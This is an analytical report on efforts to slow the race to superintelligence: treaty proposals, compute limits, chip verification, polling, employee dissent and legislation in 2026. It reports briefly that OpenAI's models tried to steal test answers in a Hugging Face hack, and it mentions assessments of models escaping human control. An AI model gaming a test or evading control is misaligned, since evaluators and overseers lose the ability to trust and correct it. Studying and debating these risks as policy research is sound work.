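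Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show what will not work. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to one work in the review, rivals will not regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead, and the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers felt vulnerable.

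Hatz included only works that made recommendations about AI, so researchers who thought nuclear history held no lessons for AI were less likely to appear in the review. The review is a good guide to how researchers use the comparison between AI and nuclear technology, but it is weaker evidence that the comparison is sound.

### Narrower AI as a substitute

Campaigners say that people could keep most of the benefits of AI without superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty based on this principle, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues admit that this would mean giving up some future benefits and would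 be costly for the industry and financial markets.

Dasdan lists "None" for substitutes, because anyone who settles for weaker AI risks falling behind. The two sides are thinking of different users. A refrigerator that uses a safer chemical keeps food cold whatever the neighbours use, and a hospital that reads scans with a narrow AI tool loses nothing if another hospital has a more capable one. But an army's AI is worth less if the enemy's is better, and so is a trading firm's if its competitors have stronger systems. Existing tools could therefore satisfy many customers, but not the people who most want to win the race.

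Underground testing was a substitute with the same weakness, but both superpowers could use it, so neither fell behind by accepting the test ban. Existing AI could also serve as a substitute without putting either side behind, if each side were confident that the other had nothing better.

### Defining and checking a limit

Regulators can identify a CFC by its formula, but they have no comparable test for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would instead limit the number of floating-point operations (single calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers) used to train a model.

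| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit would be strict enough to forbid anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

A limit on computing is easier to enforce than a ban on "superintelligence", but the amount of computing does not measure danger. Engineers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, then after three years a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research on AI algorithms. This brings back the problem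 of definition, because someone must decide which research the ban covers.

Enforcement would depend mainly on chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Governments would track new chips from the factory, find the existing ones, and inspect how their owners used them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building. Running at about half their top speed, 16 H100s would need roughly two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations, so it would be hard to break that limit with a small hidden group of chips.

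Hatz urges caution in comparing chips with uranium because chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect, and because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. Baker, whose study of nuclear verification she includes in her review, nevertheless concludes that governments could probably make AI about as easy to check as nuclear weapons if they concentrated on hardware and began preparing early.

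Inspections could also expose secrets. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that records detailed enough to rule out a secret training run may also reveal how a company trains its models. Cryptography might one day make it possible to verify what chips have been doing without revealing the details. But as AI gets better at analysing data, inspectors will learn more from the same records, including what the other side wanted to hide. Politicians who oppose an agreement can also use any remaining uncertainty to demand more inspections, as they could during the test-ban talks.

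Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare very large training runs and let each other monitor them. This would warn both countries of a breakthrough without stopping either from pursuing one. But a country that expected its lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to join.

An AI treaty modeled on the 1963 test ban would limit huge training runs, which are fairly visible, and leave research on algorithms unrestricted. It might slow the race, but companies would probably spend more on finding algorithms that need less computing power.

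### Does leading still bring prestige?

Leading in chemical weapons brings a country shame, but Dasdan argues that leading in AI brings prestige, so a company or government that holds back can look weak. Nuclear weapons bring both prestige and shame. Dasdan revised the paper in November 2026 and still rated the reputational harm from leading in AI as low.

Parts of the industry have become less comfortable with leading. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning, and the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. Thorbecke mentions reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Thorbecke's October column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), notes that Anthropic had warned prospective investors in its share prospectus about "existential" dangers.

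These events are weaker evidence of shame than they appear. Companies have to disclose risks in a prospectus, and a company that calls for a slowdown can gain prestige because the call suggests it is far enough ahead for slowing down to matter. The frightened employees may still be proud to work at the best laboratory. Nobody has shown that frontier companies are finding it harder to recruit.

Government leaders have changed even less. President Trump responded to the September calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Recklessness probably became more embarrassing in 2026, but being ahead in the race was still something to boast about. Embarrassment about recklessness could help a campaign for safety rules, but Tegmark and Miller want people to be ashamed of the race itself.

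### When fear of losing control is enough

The advocates respond to the problem of rivalry by arguing that a superintelligence nobody can control would be a disaster for the winner of the race as well as the loser. Whether that prospect would stop a government from racing depends on how likely its leaders think the disaster is.

Suppose that two countries can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If one races alone and nothing goes wrong, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each gets 5. If either loses control, both get −100. For simplicity, the risk of losing control is the same whether one country races or both do. At a risk of 1%, racing alone is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9.

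| What the countries do | Value to the first country at 1% risk | Value at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Only the first country races | 8.9 | −1.0 |
| Both race | 4.0 | −5.5 |
| Only its rival races | 1.0 | −8.2 |

At a 1% risk, the first country does better by racing no matter what its rival does, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Martin described among AI companies. At a 10% risk, it does better by holding back if its rival also holds back, but it will still race if it expects the rival to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these invented values, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at a risk of about 3.6%.

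Dasdan thinks the AI race is plausibly a prisoner's dilemma but has not proved it, and acknowledges that Katzke and Futerman (2024) regard the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust. If Katzke and Futerman are right, stigma does not have to outweigh the benefits of racing. Campaigners would need to convince leaders that the danger is real, and inspectors would need to convince each government that the other was holding back. However, leaders who are confident that their own scientists can control AI would still see a prisoner's dilemma.

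### Would stigma in America bind China?

If American engineers became ashamed of racing, they might leave Anthropic or OpenAI, but Chinese engineers care more about what colleagues and officials in China think. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

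Disapproval can influence people abroad, as European opposition to genetically modified crops influenced Zambia. Chinese AI companies have recently become more open about safety, which Thorbecke attributes partly to the debate in other countries and partly to pressure at home. Tencent published an 81-page report on its latest model that included outside tests for severe risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced a model's hacking ability. Thorbecke contrasts these steps with an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that developers published safety reports for only 3.6% of them.

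These steps suggest that expectations about testing can spread across borders, even between rivals. They are not evidence that a norm against racing can spread too, because a company can publish a long safety report and still train a stronger model. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worried Americans, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace".

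### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay. He had called for a global slowdown, but also wanted the United States to keep its lead by refusing to sell China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI.

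The Baruch Plan failed over a similar objection. Guo's answer is therefore poor evidence of how China would respond to a limit that applied equally to both countries.

The same government takes some of the risks seriously. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, lists loss of control among them, and officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Wang Ruomeng, of China's main economic planning agency, said that no company, industry or country could deal with AI safety alone. Thorbecke also thinks the Communist Party has little reason to tolerate machines that could threaten its power, and Tegmark made a similar point to Ball. These risks give Chinese leaders a motive to control AI inside China, but they could do so without slowing its development.

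### What Trump and Xi settled

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two governments did agree to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The United States and China described these talks differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still refers to an "AI Dialogue". The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but a treaty would have to specify which systems it covered.

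In Shenzhen, Xi said that China and the United States should cooperate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

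Bessent reported the most specific result, which was that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement might not cover a drone that chooses its own target, because that might not count as a "major" action. Few generals would want a machine to start a major operation anyway, so the promise restricts both countries little.

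Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military understanding.

The autumn talks gave the United States and China a way to discuss accidents and a shared statement that humans should stay in control. They did not limit the training of new models, provide for inspections or set penalties, so they are on the lowest rung of the ladder of interventions. They could still be useful, because officials who already talk regularly will find it easier to negotiate after a serious incident. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

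### What would change the odds

| Feature | Possible change | Likely effect on the chance of a binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Economic value | Investors stop expecting large profits | Higher, because companies have less to lose |
| Military value | Armies come to depend on frontier models | Much lower |
| Substitutes | Existing tools meet most customers' needs | Higher for national laws, but little change between rivals |
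| Visible harm | An AI system escapes control and kills people | Much higher for a time, unless each country blames the other |
| Definition | Experts agree on tests for particular dangerous abilities | Somewhat higher |
| Verification | Chips can prove how their owners use them without revealing secrets | Higher if both governments already want a limit |
| Leading actors | Cheaper methods let many groups train frontier models | Lower, because more developers must comply |
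| Prestige or shame | Engineers and officials become ashamed of racing | Higher in that country, but only a treaty if rivals feel the same or want a limit for other reasons |

Visible harm could change faster than any of the others. One of the works that Hatz reviewed found that the atomic bomb led governments to seriously discuss, between 1944 and 1951, proposals that would normally have seemed extreme. If an AI disaster created a similar opportunity, governments with no agreed definition or system of inspection might waste it arguing about both.

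## Public opposition and government action on AI, 2023 to 2026

No AI disaster on that scale had happened by December 2026. But in July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, in which its models tried to steal the answers to a test. By the end of the year, the heads of AI companies had asked governments to regulate their companies, researchers were arguing openly with their employers, and legislators in Washington and London had introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

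Campaigners expect disapproval to make AI work less prestigious, then to make hiring and raising money more expensive, and finally to lead to a law. Evidence of each step should appear in polls, pay, share prices or legislation, but so far most of it comes from polls.

### What the polls asked

Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" is based on a survey of 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 5% wanted advanced AI "as quickly as possible". That answer does not mention a race or regulation, although the institute describes the people who chose it as supporting "fast, unregulated development". The 64% who opposed developing superhuman AI for now included people who thought nobody should ever develop it. About 31%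 chose neither position, and Tegmark's 95% includes all of them.

The 64% figure is more reliable, because other pollsters got similar results. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a summer 2025 survey in which 67% supported and 16% opposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. In another survey, described in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Verasight's question did not mention that China might keep developing such AI during a pause, and some people would presumably have answered differently if it had.

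Pollsters have also asked whether AI is developing too fast. The 2023 figures below come from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, and the next row comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The last row comes from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, which Labow (2026) summarises in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

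| Survey of Americans | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Pollsters word their questions differently, so small changes mean little. Even so, most of the increase came before the events that made AI a big political story. The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast rose by one point between February and September 2026, a period in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an Anthropic researcher resigned in alarm and the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

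Other questions show a similar pattern. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, months before the hack. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, barely up from 50% a year earlier. Opinion changed most among young people. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, even though young people had taken up AI readily. They can evidently disapprove of a product and still use it, which limits how much their disapproval hurts the companies.

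In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults also said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Competing with China, the main reason officials give for racing, therefore matters less to the public than keeping AI under human control.

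### How much voters care

Public opinion puts little pressure on politicians unless it affects how people vote. In an NBC News poll before the November 2026 midterm elections, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters were most concerned about the economy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. These results are compatible because voters can care about an issue without ranking it first.

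Local votes were more decisive. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres, most of them proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and opponents of data centres won 39. But Democrats who emphasised the issue in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. The article suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so opposing them gave nobody an advantage. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult races were the most willing to campaign on the issue.

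These votes are the clearest case so far of public hostility turning into binding rules, and they took about a year. But they concerned data centre construction, and voters worried mainly about electricity prices. A company that cannot build in one county can build in another, and a ban on new data centres does not affect what companies train in existing ones. If enough places refuse, computing will become more expensive for everyone, including frontier developers. The opposition looks more like a dispute over a power station than the spread of disgust from AI products to AI research that Miller predicted.

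Neither party has a clear advantage with the public on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Tegmark's critics feared that his campaign would make AI as partisan as climate change, but that had not happened by the autumn of 2026. However, parties have less reason to act on AI if they expect little credit for it.

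### Letters, resignations and arguments at work

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to drop some of their limits on military use, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging the companies to refuse. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter on the government's tactics: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The signatories were trying to create common knowledge across rival companies, much as Tegmark had proposed, though about weapons rather than superintelligence.

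The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July was much larger, with 1,224 signatures by the blogger thezvi's count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It warned that AI could soon automate AI research and get beyond human control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Thezvi's post also reproduced estimates of how many employees had signed by the first evening.

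| Company | Share who had signed | Signatures | Employees listed on LinkedIn, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares probably understate how researchers felt, because the totals include sales and office staff. They are still well below the 25% at which the groups in Centola's experiments changed their convention, and signing once is much easier than objecting every day. Signing was also safe, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed and both companies endorsed the letter. In Granovetter's terms, even an employee with a high threshold could sign once the boss had. The letter therefore made shared worry public, but it is weak evidence of how many employees would defy their employer.

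Dean Ball, who had argued against Tegmark's prohibition in 2025 and now works at OpenAI, signed the letter. He wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. The wording that attracted people like Ball disappointed people like Nate Soares, whose institute wants to halt progress towards superintelligence and who thought the letter played down the danger.

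Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who had gained remarkable influence over company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees said they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson instead attributed the change to what the company was seeing in its own technology.

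This supports Miller's view that talent is a chokepoint, since a company can hardly ignore people it cannot replace. But the researchers did not have to be ashamed of their work to use that power. Many were frightened by the work, and they used their position to change the company instead of leaving. Campaigners who make these researchers outcasts might lose the people who have so far done the most to change company policy.

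Their influence had limits. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. In November more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic said many employees had come to doubt that the strongest unreleased models could ever be released safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some wanted to stop training new models and feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

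Protesters also gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters that month. Wright (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that both companies kept training more powerful models anyway. So the dissent may have delayed some work and changed what the companies told legislators, but it had not stopped the race.

### Has disapproval cost the companies anything?

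If AI work were becoming shameful, frontier companies should find it harder to recruit, or have to pay more than other employers for the same skills. No one has published figures that show either. Pay has risen, and Curi reports packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. High pay can reflect prestige as easily as stigma, and companies were offering these sums in 2025, when they were competing for a few people they all admired.

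One hint of a connection between stigma and regulation comes from an OpenAI investor, who said that chief executives must take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If the investor is right, reckless companies already have trouble keeping those researchers. A company can avoid this problem by joining a more careful rival in asking for rules while continuing to race.

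Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, says that financiers now have to consider the cost of public hostility to data centres. On 5 November, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq fell by 5.5%. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, about returns on AI spending and about whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. The last worry is a real cost of public opposition, but it came from fear of new rules rather than shame about owning the shares.

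Anthropic went public later that month in what Wright calls a record-breaking debut. Tegmark and the other signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* had timed their appeal to the share sale. Some investors may have stayed away, but too few to prevent the sale from succeeding.

### Company heads ask for rules

Amodei published his call for a slowdown in mid-September. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it too. OpenAI's chief scientist later proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Altman called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while.

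One explanation is that the companies are stuck in the prisoner's dilemma Martin described and want a government to release them from it. Another is self-interest. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and that it was telling prospective investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would benefit the leader. Expensive testing rules might also keep out smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests.

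Both explanations imply that company heads will ask for regulation, so these requests don't help to decide between the two. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports a rule that would make it lose its lead. Its earlier record is weak evidence against the most cynical view. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic was already warning in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development, before the hack became public and before most of the political pressure.

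Amodei's November essay also competes with Tegmark's attempt to make racing shameful. Amodei wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of AI developers, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. If the public accepts this, it will condemn careless developers and admire careful ones, and Anthropic has spent years presenting itself as the careful one. Stigma against carelessness could still help bring about testing laws, but it would make a prohibition less likely, because people would think some developers could be trusted to build superintelligence.

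The November proposals did not immediately win over Congress. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled and Republicans were following Trump's lead. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had earlier compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

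### Bills to ban superintelligence

Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that by 8 September legislators in both the United States and Britain wanted to ban superintelligence. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning signs of it, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Congress has not passed it. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that improves itself, a priority for 2027.

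Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. They could pass an AI bill, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would require two-thirds of each house. Tegmark's coalition would therefore have to persuade many Republicans, and the support of people like Bannon might help.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills seldom pass without the government's help, and three days later more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back this one. According to Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Britain to use its 2027 presidency of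 the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The letter's signatories make up only about 5% of Parliament, and many sit in the House of Lords, whose members don't face general elections. Still, a ban on superintelligence now has supporters in every large party, except perhaps those furthest to the left or right. Such broad support would have seemed odd in 2023.

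On 30 November Burnham took up part of the campaigners' request. He said that humans must always keep control of AI and proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. He indicated that a British AI law should wait until there were international principles. This diplomacy places little burden on the companies, and the campaigners did not get the ban they had requested.

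### Rules already in force

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding general law on AI. It requires companies to test their most capable general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and can restrict or withdraw a model.

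However, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and before anyone had organised a campaign to stigmatise the AI race. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later, as those models became prominent, and agreed on the final text in December 2023. Worry about AI influenced them, but so did the EU's habit of regulating products that might be unsafe.

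The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois require less. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company that pays a single researcher hundreds of millions of dollars could afford that, though it might be more concerned about the publicity.

The Trump administration opposes regulation but has used existing powers over frontier models. In the summer of 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These actions are the strongest federal intervention so far because they kept products off the market. Nolan describes a system with few rules and little transparency. Officials were worried about what the models could do in the wrong hands, and there is no sign that public disapproval made them act.

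The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and confirmed in October that it had sent them legal demands for information. This is a mild version of Miller's suggestion that prosecutors could use existing laws against AI developers. The inquiry could lead to a binding order, but the agency polices unfair and deceptive practices, so an order would more likely deal with what companies tell customers than with how fast they train models.

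| Action | Rung on the ladder | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham's compact | Official statement | Proposed |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Disclosure duty | Enacted |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Disclosure duty and mandatory testing | In force |
| American export controls on new models | Close to licensing | Used in the summer of 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | None yet | Under way |
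| Amodei's proposals | Mandatory testing and some limits | Proposed |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Pause and prohibition | Not passed |
| Sobel's bill | Prohibition | Opposed by the government |
| Local votes against data centres | Limits or prohibition, on buildings only | Opponents won 39 of 41 |

Campaigners against superintelligence have had the most influence on the two bills, neither of which is law. The general rules that already bind frontier developers came from ordinary product regulation, state politics and national security.

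### Leaders' statements

At the United Nations in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". These countries are about 11% of the UN's members, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink thought necessary for a norm cascade. The declaration was also not aimed specifically at racing. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) wanted governments to go further by licensing AI companies, holding their executives criminally liable for serious harm and halting work on AI that improves itself.

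That week, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. He had already called the appeals for a slowdown a "HOAX" that would weaken the United States against China. In October he announced an AI task force. In early November, around the midterms, he said, "I don't mind guardrails", but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, but this did not change his policy, perhaps because so few of them considered AI the most important issue.

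### What else could explain 2026

The Hugging Face hack is the most obvious alternative to stigma as an explanation. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed the hack, and Nolan attributes much of the alarm inside and outside the companies to it. The UN's scientific panel on AI also mentioned the hack when it warned in September that safeguards were failing. The hack cannot explain the shift in public opinion, which mostly came earlier, but it probably explains why politicians began to treat that opinion as urgent.

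The effect of insiders' warnings is harder to separate from that of the hack because the warnings followed it so closely. They made the danger more credible, and colleagues' support made it difficult to dismiss Coxon's resignation as one person's grievance. But Sobel introduced his bill several days before Amodei published his essay, so the company heads' change of position did not cause the bill. In Britain, campaigners had a direct part in the effort, since the campaign group ControlAI published the lawmakers' letter. But they seem to have worked by persuading politicians that superintelligence is dangerous, not by making its developers disreputable.

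Fear of job losses is more widespread than either. In May, CBS News (2026) found that a majority of Americans expected AI to take away jobs. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks replacing him on the motorway. Someone in his position may want protection for drivers and care little about superintelligence. Similarly, fear of higher electricity bills was enough to produce the votes against data centres.

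Self-interest best explains the details of what companies now support. Curi was told that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it. Public hostility can also lead to this, because a company has no reason to negotiate over a law it expects to defeat. Stigma may therefore have contributed to the companies' change of position even if every executive acted out of self-interest.

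One sign that a norm may be forming is that the leading companies now feel obliged to justify themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in such justifications. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". After the share sale, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that AI systems are safe. Companies that saw nothing wrong with racing would not need to say such things. But the leading companies are defending themselves against a charge of recklessness, and they still present building the most capable AI as a worthy aim.

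### What would show that stigma mattered

Recruitment would be the easiest place to look for stigma. A researcher could compare how often engineers turn down offers from frontier laboratories and from other employers that want the same skills, such as chip designers, before and after September 2026. If frontier laboratories lost more candidates at the same pay, and the candidates cited what friends or colleagues would think, that would be evidence of stigma. Citing fear of extinction would instead be evidence that warnings work. The companies have these records but have not published them.

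If investors demanded higher returns from frontier AI companies than from other companies with the same business and legal risks, that would be evidence of stigma. Share prices that fall only on news of possible regulation are not. A large fund publicly refusing to buy Anthropic's shares on moral grounds would be early evidence.

The new Congress will provide a test of the last step. If it votes on Casar's ban on self-improving AI and stigma matters, members should be more likely to support the ban where more of their voters condemn the race itself, even after allowing for local worries about jobs and electricity. The evidence would be stronger if some of those members also returned money they had taken from the industry. If Congress instead passes a law soon after another hack, and support is equally strong where few people condemn the race, the hack will be the better explanation.
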